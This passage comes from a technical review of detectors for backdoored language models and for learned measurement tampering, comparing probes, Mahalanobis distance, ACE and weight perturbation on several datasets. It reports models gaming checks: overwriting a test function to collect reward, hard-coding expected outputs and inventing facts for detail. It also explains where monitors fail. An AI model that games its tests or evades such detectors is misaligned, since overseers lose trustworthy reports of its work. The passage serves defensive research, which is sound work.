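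Results on Llama's Hemisphere and natural language inference tasks are also evidence against the idea that activation detectors merely read the names. The prompts contained the same two sets of names, but detection was close to chance. The model apparently has to use the distinction between the two sets before it shows up strongly in the activations. On modular addition, Mistral may have represented the distinction without acting on it.

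If the context reading is right, the results are less likely to carry over to detecting tampering. Each of these prompts contains a name that indicates one of two characters, and fine-tuning taught the model to sort the names into two groups. A model that decides whether to tamper may have no such cue in its prompt. It would have to conclude something like "this is a case for tampering" while reasoning, and a detector would have to find that conclusion.

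A quirky model may also contain a fairly localised switch. EleutherAI took pairs of prompts that were identical except for the character and estimated the effect of swapping activations between them, one connection at a time. On several tasks, a single connection between two late layers (the feed-forward blocks of layers 30 and 31) seemed to play a large part in switching between Alice's and Bob's behaviour. This method can't serve as a detector, because it requires knowing which prompts are Bob's. EleutherAI suggests that the model might compute both answers to every question and choose between them at the end. If so, its features might look much the same in both contexts but affect the answer differently.

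That would be a reason to prefer attribution to activations, and attribution did help on some tasks. On Mistral's natural language inference questions, Mahalanobis distance scored 0.568 and an attribution-based detector scored 0.925. But EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* concludes that no attribution method consistently beat baselines that use only activations. The many activation methods hardly count as separate attempts. Across tasks and layers, Mahalanobis distance scores had a correlation of 0.97 with local outlier factor scores and 0.99 with scores from a method that counts features never active on trusted data. Their correlation with an attribution detector's scores was 0.60.

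### A trigger that the model has to infer

The software-engineer backdoor removes the telltale word in a different way, since the model has to work out the user's job from a biography. After 16,384 training samples, Gemma 2-2B behaved as intended on 98% of normal prompts and 97% of triggered ones. Keenan and colleagues report these AUROCs:

| Detector | What it reads | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | Activations | 0.454 |
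| Mahalanobis distance | Activations | 0.554 |
| Mahalanobis++ (normalised activations) | Activations | 0.581 |
| TED | Activations | 0.761 |
| Weight perturbation | Losses under changed weights | 0.982 |

Mahalanobis distance did far better on the fixed tag than it does here, as we would expect if it had relied on the tag being unusual. A software engineer's biography is not unusual among other biographies, and the network presumably represents the profession along directions that trusted prompts already use.

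The result for weight perturbation is encouraging because it shows that a detector can work without an odd word in the prompt. But only the cue was subtle. The reply was still the same three hostile words, so the method may have detected the processing behind a very unusual response without identifying what triggered it. Tampering by a capable agent would look like ordinary work. An experiment closer to tampering would train the model to give software engineers slightly worse but normal-looking advice, so that neither the prompt nor the reply stood out.

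Keenan and colleagues' test on a quirky model offers partial evidence here, because the method separated its two characters, Bob and Alice, perfectly even though both give ordinary replies. In a plot of how closely the losses moved together, the prompts grouped first by answer ("True" or "False") and then, within each answer, by character, so the method picked up something besides the reply.

However, the test was much easier than Johnston and colleagues'. It covered only addition, kept the original two names, used test questions as difficult as those in training, and scored the prompts offline. Activation detectors also do very well on addition. Under the harder conditions, with varied names and harder questions, Mahalanobis distance combined across layers also scored 1.000 online on Llama's addition task. We therefore can't conclude from a perfect score on addition that weight perturbation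 depends less on the cue than activation detectors do.

### Do only activation detectors need a localised cue?

The software-engineer result might suggest that activation detectors need a localised cue and weight perturbation doesn't. Both halves of that are too strong.

The problem isn't limited to activation detectors, since STRIP and TeCO don't use activations and did poorly on WaNet's warped images. Activation detectors need anomalous inputs to produce unusual activations. A localised cue doesn't guarantee success, since Mahalanobis distance failed on Sentiment with Llama even though the character's name is a highly localised cue. Such a cue isn't strictly necessary either, as TED's 0.761 on the biographies shows. An odd tag usually produces unusual activations, but an inferred profession apparently doesn't, at least in a form that Mahalanobis distance can use.

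The evidence that weight perturbation works without a localised cue comes from one topic trigger in one small model, with a fixed reply. It would be stronger if the method also worked on Llama's Sentiment task with varied names and hard questions, where the model is quirky, the replies are ordinary and Mahalanobis distance is close to chance. Even then, each prompt would still contain a name that determines which rule the model uses. A further test could replace the names with a condition spread over several sentences, such as a hard task, a careless checker and an easy way to cheat, and include any two of the three in many trusted prompts. Passing that test would show that a detector can work without anything much like a trigger.

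## What experiments on tampering datasets found

The most direct evidence on detecting tampering comes from four text datasets that Roger and colleagues released in 2023, together with scores for several simple detectors. Three of the datasets appeared earlier as examples (the Python vault, the bank-account stories and the Python functions), and the fourth contains instructions for rewriting texts. The experiments are three years old and used language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters, which predicted measurements rather than choosing actions. But two of the detectors are closely related to backdoor defences, so their results give some idea of how well such methods detect tampering.

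### The four datasets

Each vault snippet contains one to four actions by the protector and three to five by the robber, and running it shows whether the diamond is still there. Roger and colleagues built eight versions of the dataset, each omitting a random quarter of the hard templates, which shows how much a score depends on the particular tricks in the data. Half of the untrusted training snippets have three positive readings, 35% have three negative ones and 15% have a mixture.

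In the stories, GPT-4 supplies the plans, the readings and the ground-truth labels. A reading counts as positive only if GPT-4 predicts that the auditor would see enough money and notice nothing suspicious. Every story stops before the AI carries out its plan, so the ground-truth label is GPT-4's prediction of how a fictional plan would turn out. In some untrusted stories, outside hackers try to make it look as if the AI has missed its target, so a plot to deceive the auditor isn't enough to show that the profit is fake.

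The text properties dataset is the most complicated. Each input is a text from the web, preceded by a numbered list of conditional instructions for rewriting it. The last instruction is always to add expressions of joy, confident predictions about the future and a disguised reference to a film if its condition holds. A GPT model carries out the instructions. GPT-4 then checks the new text for positive emotions, predictions and a reference to a film, and the three results are the measurements. The truth is whether the last condition held, which GPT-4 evaluates separately.

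Tampering happens when other instructions add similar material. In one example, the text is a patent description of an engine, and it doesn't meet the last condition, that the text contains an example. All three answers are still yes, because the technical tone triggers "hopeful and happy anticipation", the scientific language triggers a discussion of prediction markets, and the niche topic triggers a reference to an action film. Trusted inputs never include these look-alike changes.

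In the function dataset, a fake positive is a wrong function that passes all its tests. One simple example should add two numbers but returns twice the first, and its only tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. Some problems come with published solutions, which serve as the correct functions. Many more problems were written by AI, and for these Roger and colleagues treat GPT-4's programs as correct, estimating that fewer than 5% are wrong. They also had AI models write faulty functions that would fail only some tests, for example by mishandling an edge case.

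The last two columns of this table give the AUROC with which each network predicts the measurements on untrusted inputs:

| Dataset | Trusted inputs | Training examples | Fakes among untrusted positives | Model | Single measurements | Whether all are positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vault | Easy actions only | 25,000 per version | 20% | Codegen 350M | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Stories | Simple English, fewer plot elements | 3,825 | about 45% | Pythia 1.4B | 0.92 | 0.91 |
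| Text properties | No look-alike changes | 5,313 | about 9% | MPT 7B | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Functions | At most four lines | 113,560 | 11% | Codegen 2B | 0.77 | 0.80 |

These figures are rough, since the paper's appendices give values for the vault and the functions that differ by up to 0.07. They still show that the vault and the stories are the fairer tests of a detector. If a network can barely predict which tests a function will pass, its activations may contain little information about whether the function is correct, in which case no detector could do well.

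### Scoring only the positive cases

Roger and colleagues compare only real and fake positives because one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. If a coding AI writes a faulty function that passes every test, the fault may end up in the product. Overseers can give a low reward to a correct function that looks faulty without doing much harm, and this encourages the AI to write code that both works and looks right. The comparison also keeps a detector from scoring well just by predicting the measurements, because the measurements are positive in every case.

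For the vault, Roger and colleagues also removed from the test set cases where the diamond is safe but somebody has tampered anyway, so that at least one reading would have been positive even without the diamond. These cases make up half of the generated data and stay in the training set. The test excludes them because a detector of missing diamonds and a detector of tampering would treat them differently, yet either could remove an AI's incentive to tamper.

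This choice probably makes anomaly detectors look better than they are. It removes the safe-diamond cases with the strangest code and keeps those that look most like trusted snippets. The fake positives always contain at least one hard action, because the easy actions never produce three positive readings without a diamond. A detector that only picked out hard actions would therefore have an advantage.

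### Methods close to backdoor defences

The simplest baseline is the one that resembles a classic backdoor defence, fine-tuning a language model on the trusted set:

1. Train the model on trusted inputs to predict whether all the measurements are positive.
2. Apply it to untrusted inputs whose measurements are all positive.
3. Treat a low prediction as a sign of tampering.

This works if the model has learned to predict whether the diamond is there rather than whether the readings are positive. In a variant, the researcher first trains the model to predict measurements on all the data, then freezes it and trains only a probe on the trusted set. The other simple baseline uses the measurement predictor's confidence that all readings will be positive, with no separate step on trusted data. The hope is that this confidence is lower when something odd is happening.

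Dirtiness probing is closer to the anomaly detectors that researchers test on backdoors:

1. Take the measurement predictor's activations at the position where it predicts whether all readings are positive.
2. Train a probe to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted positives, both real and fake.
3. Flag the untrusted positives that look least like trusted ones.

Roger and colleagues use one technique that depends on fake positives being more unusual than real ones. For this technique, they leave out negative cases because these are unusual for reasons unrelated to tampering.

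The method resembles the Mahalanobis distance but isn't the same. Suppose, as a simplification, that the activations $h(x)$ of trusted and untrusted positives follow bell curves with means $\mu_T$ and $\mu_U$ and the same covariance $\Sigma$. The best probe then scores an input, up to a constant, by

$$(h(x)-\mu_T)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\mu_U-\mu_T).$$

The Mahalanobis distance counts movement in every direction, while this score counts movement only in the direction in which untrusted positives differ from trusted ones on average. If real and fake positives have means $\mu_R$ and $\mu_F$, fakes get higher scores on average only if

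$$(\mu_F-\mu_R)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\mu_U-\mu_T) > 0.$$

For this score to detect tampering well, tampering must move the activations further in the direction that marks untrusted inputs in general, so being unusual in some other way is not enough. For example, if ordinary novelty moves the activations by 3 standard deviations, tampering moves them by another 3 in a perpendicular direction, and a fifth of untrusted positives are fake, the score would have an AUROC of only about 0.66, compared with 0.98 for a probe pointing in the tampering direction.

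### Methods that use the structure of tampering

Probing for evidence of tampering relies on the idea that failed attempts leave contradictory readings:

1. Collect the untrusted inputs on which some measurements are positive and others negative.
2. Train a probe on the measurement predictor's activations to distinguish these inputs from trusted ones.
3. Use the probe to score untrusted inputs whose measurements are all positive.

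Like the dirtiness probe, this probe learns to separate trusted inputs from some of the untrusted ones, so it might learn to recognise hard actions or elaborate prose rather than anything specific to tampering. Roger and colleagues tried a variation that helps to check this. They added untrusted inputs with only negative readings to the "no evidence of tampering" group, which then also contained hard inputs. On the vault, the probe worked about as well as before, so it was probably detecting more than difficulty. On the stories, the variation worked less well, so the question remains open there.

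Another variation, adding the untrusted positives to the "no evidence" group, failed in practice, perhaps because some of them are fakes and so have the wrong label. For the stories, using GPT-4's direct answers about whether the auditor would notice signs of interference made no significant difference.

Exclusion fine-tuning relies on the idea that real readings agree because they have a common cause. It starts from the measurement predictor and trains it further:

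1. Keep training it to predict each single measurement on all the data.
2. Train its prediction that *all* readings are positive only on trusted inputs and on untrusted inputs with at least one negative reading.
3. Use that second prediction to score the untrusted positives.

The second step leaves out every case that could be a fake positive. If the network separately computes whether the diamond is there and whether each reading is falsified, Roger and colleagues hope that the "all positive" prediction will stay connected to the diamond but not to the falsified readings.

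Their own check makes this explanation doubtful. Exclusion fine-tuning scored 0.89 on the vault, and 0.90 when they trained only the "all positive" part and dropped the separate training on single measurements. They conclude that the explanation is unlikely to account for the method's fairly good result, so the result isn't good evidence that a common cause inside the network helps to detect tampering.

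### Erasing the measurements

Probing after concept erasure fits neither group. It uses no contradictory readings and doesn't look for unusual inputs, but tries to remove the information that would lead a probe astray:

1. Find the direction $d$ from the average activations of untrusted inputs with a negative reading to those of untrusted positives.
2. Remove the component of every activation vector along $d$.
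3. Train a probe on the trusted set to predict whether all measurements are positive, using what is left.

The probe then can't simply read off the predicted measurements, so it may have to use the truth instead. A two-number example shows how this could work. Let the first activation be 1 if the diamond is there and 0 otherwise, and let the second be 1 if all the readings are positive. Real positives are at $(1,1)$, fake positives at $(0,1)$ and negatives at $(0,0)$. If a share $p$ of the untrusted positives is fake, then $d = (1-p,\,1)$. After the erasure, the positions along the remaining direction are proportional to

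$$\text{real: } p, \qquad \text{negative: } 0, \qquad \text{fake: } -(1-p).$$

Trusted positives are in the same place as real positives, so a probe that learns to rank trusted positives above trusted negatives will also rank real positives above fakes. But the trusted groups are only $p$ apart, so if fakes are rare, noise can easily hide the difference the probe has to learn.

Roger and colleagues varied the ratio of fake to real positives in the vault dataset. Erasure beat the other methods when fakes were relatively common, while the dirtiness probe and the probe for evidence of tampering stayed accurate across the whole range. Roger and colleagues suggest combining methods, since a defender wouldn't know the true share of fakes.

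### Results on the vault

The probe for evidence of tampering scored 0.93 on the vault, the dirtiness probe 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. Erasure did better on average than exclusion fine-tuning but varied more between versions of the dataset. All four methods beat the simple baselines. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) gives the best method's published 2023 score as 0.95 on the vault, rather than 0.93, and 0.86 on the stories.

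The close scores of the first two methods are encouraging for transfer. A general method that looks for unfamiliar processing came within 0.02 of one that uses contradictory measurements, even though the normal test cases were also outside the trusted set. The main reservation is that the test set excludes the safe-diamond cases that an anomaly detector would be most likely to flag.

Roger and colleagues also trained a probe on the true labels, which a real defender wouldn't have, as a ceiling to compare these scores against. Their descriptions of how close the techniques come to this ceiling contradict each other. In the results for the vault, they write that no technique comes close. In a summary of the datasets, they write that four techniques come close, and in the discussion that techniques almost match the ceiling on both the vault and the stories.

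For the vault, it matters little which description is right, because AUROC cannot exceed 1 and a score of 0.93 is therefore at most 0.07 below the ceiling. The ceiling also depends on how one trains the probe, which did better at 16 times the usual learning rate even though its training loss was no lower. For the stories, the claim that techniques almost match the ceiling seems too generous. Roger and colleagues describe that ceiling as very close to perfect, and 0.86 is well below that.

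The vault results may also depend partly on surface patterns in the code. In one test, Roger and colleagues replaced Python's keywords and symbols, along with common words from the templates, with random letters. The model's AUROC for predicting whether all readings would be positive fell only from 0.96 to 0.94, and the detectors did about as well as before. A model that used its knowledge of Python to follow the program should have done much worse. Roger and colleagues take this as a hint that the models mostly find patterns unrelated to Python's syntax.

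If so, a detector could recognise the trigger-like lines that overwrite the vault's methods even if the network never computes where the diamond is. In another test, the detectors did about equally well on snippets built only from actions that Roger and colleagues had left out of training, which makes simple memorisation less likely. But a new trick for overwriting a method can look much like one from training, so the detectors may still have relied on a general pattern in the code.

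The scores also depended on the base model. Every technique did worse on three smaller Pythia models, which had 70 to 410 million parameters and were trained on little code. Results on these models varied widely with the choice of hard actions in training, even though the largest of them predicted the measurements almost as well as Codegen did.

### Results on the stories

The ranking of methods was clearer on the stories. The probe for evidence of tampering did best. The dirtiness probe and concept erasure did somewhat worse but still beat the simple baselines, and exclusion fine-tuning did poorly. Some probes that Roger and colleagues trained on the trusted set scored significantly below 0.5, so they tended to rate fake profits as more real than genuine ones.

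Roger and colleagues attribute this to some feature that separates real from fake positives but runs opposite to what a probe naturally learns from trusted data. They don't identify the feature, but it could be how competent the plan sounds. In the trusted stories, a competent and detailed plan may be a good sign that the AI will make its profit. In the untrusted stories, a careful forgery may sound more competent than an honest scheme, especially if the honest scheme is vague or involves hacking.

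Reversing a below-chance score would give an above-chance one, but a defender without labelled examples of tampering wouldn't know to do this. Scoring below chance is a worse failure than the near-chance scores of some anomaly detectors on backdoors, because someone who trusted the probe would tend to approve the forgeries and reject the honest plans.

Roger and colleagues also made an easier version of the dataset. Its trusted set is broader and includes every story that contains no words from a list such as "cheat", "hack" and "fake". The AI's ways of making money usually don't sound like tampering, and no outsiders interfere with the audit. As far as they could measure, the dirtiness probe and the probe for evidence of tampering both solved this version completely. Both probes also did reasonably well on a version that kept the suspicious-sounding plans but no longer required trusted stories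 to use simple English.

In the easier version, as in most backdoor benchmarks, the honest cases don't look unusual. A perfect score on this version and a lower one on the original suggest that general anomaly detection can find tampering, but is less accurate when honest behaviour is also unusual. Several features of the stories changed between versions, so the experiment doesn't show how much each one mattered.

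The best probe failed on a version of the dataset in which each story states whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering. Roger and colleagues partly solved this by training a new model to recognise evidence of tampering, instead of fitting a probe to the measurement predictor, and some variants reached 0.9 to 0.95. They think the probe fails because training on measurements makes the predictor track whether the auditor will notice something. If they are right, a detector can fail because of what the network learned before anyone fitted the detector.

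### Results on rewritten texts and functions

This table shows which methods beat the simple baselines on each dataset, with scores where Roger and colleagues or Daniels and colleagues state them:

| Method | Vault | Stories | Text properties | Functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirtiness probe | Yes, 0.91 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Probe for evidence of tampering | Yes, 0.93 | Yes, 0.86 | Yes | No |
| Concept erasure | Yes | Yes | No gain reported | No |
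| Exclusion fine-tuning | Yes, 0.89 | No | No gain reported | No |

On the text properties dataset, the probe for evidence of tampering did notably better than the simple baselines but fell well below the ceiling. Its success is a little surprising, because contradictory readings can arise by chance and aren't strong evidence of tampering. They can also arise when one instruction adds excitement and no instruction adds a film. This case is similar enough to partial tampering that the probe may have learned something useful from it.

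The erasure method did not succeed on text properties, where only about 9% of the untrusted positives are fake, but it worked on the stories, where about 45% are. This fits the two-number example. However, text properties also has a harder prediction task, so this comparison doesn't establish that the low share of fakes was the cause.

On the functions dataset, no method beat the simplest baselines. Roger and colleagues were surprised that their more elaborate techniques did worse than plain fine-tuning. They attribute the low scores mainly to the network, which was bad at predicting both the test results and whether a function was correct. That can't be the whole explanation, because a probe trained on the true labels scored much higher than the simple baselines. The activations contained useful information that the detectors failed to extract.

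They don't know whether the methods or the dataset are at fault. The probe for evidence of tampering relies on a clue that the functions dataset lacks. The dirtiness probe's failure is harder to explain. A wrong function may look no stranger than a right one, because the network may process a function that omits an edge case much as it processes a complete one. Long but correct functions, however, are all unfamiliar to a detector whose trusted set contains no functions longer than four lines.

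If that explanation is right, the result suggests that anomaly detectors may transfer poorly to everyday coding tasks. However, a function that passes weak tests is a borderline case of tampering, since nobody has interfered with the tests. A coding agent that rewrites the tests might leave clearer signs in the network.

The results also depend on having untrusted data from the start. All four methods that beat the simple baselines on the vault used untrusted inputs or their measurements both to train the measurement predictor and to fit the detector. None of the results shows that a detector with only a trusted set can recognise the first case of tampering. Roger and colleagues also used the true labels to choose which techniques to present in the main part of the paper, so the published methods may look somewhat better than a defender's first choice would.

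### A later method that ignores the untrusted measurements

Daniels and colleagues tested a very different method on the vault and the stories. They study spurious correlations, in which a model learns a shortcut that fits its training data but fails elsewhere. For example, an image classifier might recognise waterbirds by the water in the background. If every waterbird in the training set is on water and every land bird is on land, classifying by the background fits the labels as well as classifying by the bird. The trusted set has the same problem, because the diamond's presence and the positive readings always go together there.

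Their method, called ACE, tries to learn both rules. It gives a network two outputs, here for the truth and for the measurements, and trains them in three steps:

1. Train both outputs to fit the labels on the trusted set.
2. Find the untrusted inputs on which the outputs already come closest to disagreeing in the expected way, with "no" for the truth and "yes" for the measurements.
3. Train the outputs to disagree more confidently on those inputs, then repeat the process.

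Let $p_1(x)$ and $p_2(x)$ be the probabilities of "yes" from the two outputs. From a group of untrusted inputs, the method picks the $k$ inputs with the largest values of $(1-p_1(x))\,p_2(x)$. If $K$ is this set, the training loss is

$$L = L_{\text{trusted}} - \frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_{x \in K}\Big[\log\big(1-p_1(x)\big) + \log p_2(x)\Big],$$

where $L_{\text{trusted}}$ measures the errors of both outputs on trusted data and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the disagreement. The outputs are free to agree on all the other untrusted inputs. Since tampering makes bad outcomes look good and not the reverse, only one kind of disagreement is possible, and the researcher knows in advance which output should represent the truth.

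ACE uses no measurements from the untrusted set. On the vault, it came within 0.01 of the probe for evidence of tampering, and on the stories it substantially outperformed the baselines. DivDis, an older method that trains the two outputs to be statistically independent, also beat the baselines but did worse than ACE, especially on the stories. The probe for evidence of tampering was the best method on both datasets.

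This result weakens the view that a good tampering detector must use several measurements. Daniels and colleagues suggest that methods like theirs could help when an AI is sophisticated enough never to leave traces of failed tampering. But ACE has to assume a minimum rate at which the two rules disagree. Daniels and colleagues set this minimum at 10%, and about 10% of the untrusted data really were fake positives. In their experiments on other datasets, ACE did poorly when the assumed minimum was well above the true rate, so it could have trouble if tampering were very rare.

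Training could also make the two outputs differ over something irrelevant, such as writing style, as long as both still fit the trusted labels. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that it is a bigger concern with tampering data, because the whole untrusted set is harder than the trusted one.

Their experiments also show how uncertain the 2023 scores are. When they reran the probe for evidence of tampering, it scored 0.985 on the vault and 0.961 on the stories, compared with the published 0.95 and 0.86. They suspect the gap comes from small differences in training the measurement predictor, such as its random starting point or the order of the data, and they warn against comparing the two sets of results directly. They also used a slightly smaller model for the stories, Pythia-1B.

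The choice of test stories probably can't explain the whole gap of 0.10. Roger and colleagues' test set has about 88 fake and 108 real positives, so a score of 0.86 has a standard error of roughly 0.03, less than a third of the gap. If retraining the same kind of predictor can change a score this much, the gap of 0.02 between the two best 2023 methods on the vault is weak evidence that one is better than the other.

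### The missing comparison with backdoors

Neither Roger and colleagues nor Daniels and colleagues report running Mahalanobis distance, an attribution method or weight perturbation on these datasets. Johnston and colleagues and Keenan and colleagues tested such detectors but report no results on tampering. None of these studies ran the same set of detectors on both backdoors and tampering, so there are no paired scores to show whether success on one predicts success on the other.

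Fine-tuning on trusted data is the closest thing to a method shared by both problems. Roger and colleagues describe it as effective against backdoors, but other techniques beat it on three of their four tampering datasets. On the functions dataset, nothing beat the simple baselines. This is some evidence against assuming that a good backdoor defence will also be good at detecting tampering. However, it concerns only one method, used for a different purpose in each problem. Fine-tuning is supposed to remove a bad behaviour from a backdoored network, whereas in the tampering experiments it has to teach the network a rule that also holds on harder inputs.

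The dirtiness probe provides some evidence to the contrary, since it looks for unfamiliar activations and beat the baselines on three datasets. But unlike the Mahalanobis distance, it learns from untrusted positives which direction counts as unfamiliar, so we can't infer from its 0.91 on the vault what the Mahalanobis distance would score there.

A direct comparison would be fairly easy to run, because Roger and colleagues published their datasets and code. One could train two copies of the same base model, one with a backdoor and one to predict the vault's measurements, and fit the same detectors to both. The comparison could include Mahalanobis distance, the dirtiness probe, weight perturbation and ACE, because none of them needs several measurements of the same outcome. ACE would suit the backdoored model because the correct answer and the model's answer agree on clean inputs and differ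 on triggered ones.

The comparison would need enough methods that matching rankings would be unlikely to occur by chance. Two unrelated rankings of three methods match exactly one time in six, but with five methods they match one time in 120. The comparison would also need several training runs of each model, given how much the score of a single method changed between 2023 and 2025. Some of the clean inputs in the backdoor test should also be unfamiliar, as in the vault.

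## Does it matter that backdoors are planted and tampering is learned?

A researcher plants a backdoor by writing bad outputs and training the model to produce them on chosen inputs. An AI company would be very unlikely to teach a model to tamper this way. The model would learn to tamper because tampering earned it reward, as in Roger and colleagues' example of a coding model that forces its unit tests to pass.

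Success at detecting planted backdoors may not carry over to tampering if a behaviour's origin affects how the network carries it out. Planting a backdoor may leave traces that make it easier to detect, while tampering learned from reward may be spread through the same processing that the network uses to earn reward without tampering. If developers train a model against a detector, they may also select for tampering that the detector misses.

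Models already cheat without anyone planting the behaviour. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) cites reports of frontier models that bypassed the code evaluating them or used test data to cheat on machine learning tasks. These are examples of reward hacking, which is getting a high reward through a flaw in how the reward is calculated. Tampering with tests is one form of it.

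### How a model learns to overwrite its tests

Wong and colleagues reproduced this on a small scale. They used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, to train the open model Qwen3-4B on 992 programming problems. The model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and each earned 0.5 points for valid code and another 3 for passing the tests. The prompt included the name of the function that would evaluate the solution, run_tests(). If the model defined its own function with that name, its version replaced the real one, and a wrong solution could get the full reward.

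Although no prompt or earlier fine-tuning encouraged cheating, cheating solutions came to outnumber correct ones in all ten training runs. With easier problems, this happened in only 60% of runs, and about 70 steps later on average.

The training algorithm, GRPO, helps explain both results. It compares the reward $r_i$ of each solution with the rewards of the other solutions to the same problem:

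$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s_r},$$

where $\bar r$ is their mean and $s_r$ their standard deviation. Solutions with a positive $A_i$ become more likely. Suppose that three of the 16 solutions are correct, one is wrong but overwrites the tests, and the other twelve fail. The first four earn 3.5 points and the rest 0.5, so the correct solutions and the cheating one all get the same $A_i$ of 1.73. If the problem is too hard for the model and only the cheating solution earns 3.5, its $A_i$ rises to 3.87. Hard problems therefore push the model towards cheating more strongly, and no honest solution gets a share of the push.

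Backdoor training specifies the output the model should give for each altered example, whereas reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model already does occasionally, using abilities it already has. This supports the expectation that learned tampering shares much of its processing with honest work. But the tampering can still be conspicuous, since the cheating solution here contains a function that an honest one has no reason to define.

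### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Researchers often give a model an unusual property by fine-tuning it on a narrow, uniform dataset. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that this can change a model's activations even on unrelated text. They examined 33 fine-tuned models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, for example about baking cakes, and others had learned to give bad advice, hide a secret word or love cats. The method has three steps:

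1. Run the model from before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 ordinary web texts.
2. At the middle layer, average the difference between their activations for each of the first five tokens (words or parts of words).
3. Translate this average difference into words, and also add it to the fine-tuned model's activations to see how its answers change.

When they did this to the cake model and asked it for a joke, it produced a heading about a method of baking cakes. They then gave the results to GPT-5 and let it ask the models five questions. GPT-5 identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. Without the results, it did so for only 39%, even with 50 questions.

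Minder and colleagues suspect that overfitting causes the trace. If every training text is about cakes, the network can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time. Removing this constant component made the models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and made two of the three models tested better at predicting other text. Even mixing in one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning texts weakened the trace considerably, though the models also tended to learn the false facts less well. Broad fine-tuning of the kind that turns a model into a chat assistant left little or no trace.

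These findings are a good reason to be careful with planted behaviours, but they don't show that backdoor benchmarks are too easy. Minder and colleagues compared two models, whereas an anomaly detector compares inputs to the same model. If fine-tuning adds the same vector $\bar\delta$ to the activations on every input, the trusted mean moves by $\bar\delta$ too, and

$$\big(h(x)+\bar\delta\big)-\big(\mu+\bar\delta\big)=h(x)-\mu.$$

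The Mahalanobis distance of every input therefore stays the same.

The benchmark becomes too easy only if the trace appears on triggered inputs but not on clean ones. This could well happen with the DEPLOYMENT backdoor. Its training data also included ordinary chats, which should weaken a trace that appears on every input, but the triggered examples all shared one tag and one reply, so the network could overfit to that combination. Mahalanobis scores rose with more backdoor training, which fits this explanation, although the model was also learning the behaviour itself more firmly.

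The quirky models give a clearer sign of such a trace. On modular addition, detectors could tell Mistral's two characters apart even though its answers barely differed between them. Fine-tuning had apparently left a detectable difference while producing almost no bad behaviour. The same concern applies to *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), a research update from Anthropic, since "sleeper agents" are language models with planted backdoors.

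Planted reward hacking raises this problem too. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) made two versions of each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, one fine-tuned on examples of reward hacking and a control fine-tuned on ordinary instructions. They trained a classifier to tell the two versions apart by their activations, then tested the classifier on further versions whose training data contained between 5% and 90% hacking examples.

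The classifier's F1 scores on these mixed versions were between 0.76 and 0.95, measured against GPT-4o's judgments of the answers. F1 combines the share of flagged answers that are hacks with the share of hacks that the classifier flags. But the training labels recorded which version wrote an answer, not whether that answer cheated, so the classifier may partly recognise a constant trace of the fine-tuning. F1 doesn't rule this out, because if 82% of a model's answers are hacks, a classifier that flags every answer gets an F1 of 0.90.

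### Detectors trained on labelled cheating

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports very high scores for detecting attempts to game tests. In the experiments, Qwen3-8B wrote and revised programs over up to three turns. It could edit the tests in one version of the task but only read them in another. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 labelled a case as cheating if Qwen3-8B had, for example, rewritten a test or hard-coded the expected outputs.

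The main detector combines simple features of the finished files with classifiers that read the model's activations. On problems not used in training, its mean per-problem AUROC was 0.997, and it caught 99% of cheating at a false-positive rate of 1%. Without the file features, the best classifier that read activations as the model wrote its code reached an AUROC of 0.987. A version that read activations from rerunning the model over the finished files reached 0.998.

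These results don't test whether anomaly detectors that work on backdoors also work on tampering. The classifiers learned from 26,329 labelled cases of cheating, whereas an anomaly detector has only a trusted set and perhaps some unlabelled data. The prompts also included an instruction to make the tests pass "by any means necessary", and the read-only version explicitly allowed the model to recognise the example inputs and print the expected outputs. An earlier read-only prompt without that permission produced no cheating in 160 attempts. So the model cheated in this collection because it was following instructions, not because the behaviour had been planted or learned from reward.

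The scores are also little evidence about whether cheating involves distinctive internal processing, because a classifier using only 22 features of the finished files reached 0.985. The activations made a clearer difference where the model couldn't edit the tests (0.997 compared with 0.973).

Even a detector trained on labelled examples can do much worse once a model learns to cheat on its own. Wong and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B to write short biographies, rewarding detail, accuracy and quality, and the model learned to invent facts to make its answers more detailed. A probe that caught 68% of invented facts in its own training data caught only about 30% of the hacks the model learned.

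Other monitors don't read activations. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests one that uses prompts, answers and scores to work out when reward hacking began in six training runs. Such a monitor could be useful, but its success wouldn't show whether a detector of unusual internal processing carries over from backdoors to sensor tampering.

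### A detector fitted only on trusted answers

A real test of transfer would fit a detector on trusted data alone and apply it to behaviour that a model learned from reward. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) come close in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. They study chat models that first learn to imitate good answers. Reinforcement learning then trains these models to get high scores from a reward model, a second network trained on people's choices between answers. The chat models may eventually get high scores for repetitive, off-topic or needlessly cautious answers.

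The trusted set consists of answers from the model after the imitation stage, much as Roger and colleagues imagine for tampering. Miao and colleagues use the Mahalanobis distance, as Johnston and colleagues do, but compute it from the reward model's internal representations of the answers. They flag a later answer if fewer than 1% of trusted answers would lie at least as far from the trusted mean, assuming a bell curve.

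Across four language models and fifteen datasets, the answers that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking were outliers, while the same models' other answers stayed close to the trusted ones. This is encouraging because it means the detector didn't treat everything the model had learned since the imitation stage as suspicious. The share of flagged answers was low early in training and rose sharply later.

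However, the method reads the reward model rather than the model that cheats, and it worked only with a special reward model. Miao and colleagues trained theirs to keep information about human preferences and discard the rest, by maximising

$$I(S;Y)-\beta\, I(X;S\mid Y).$$

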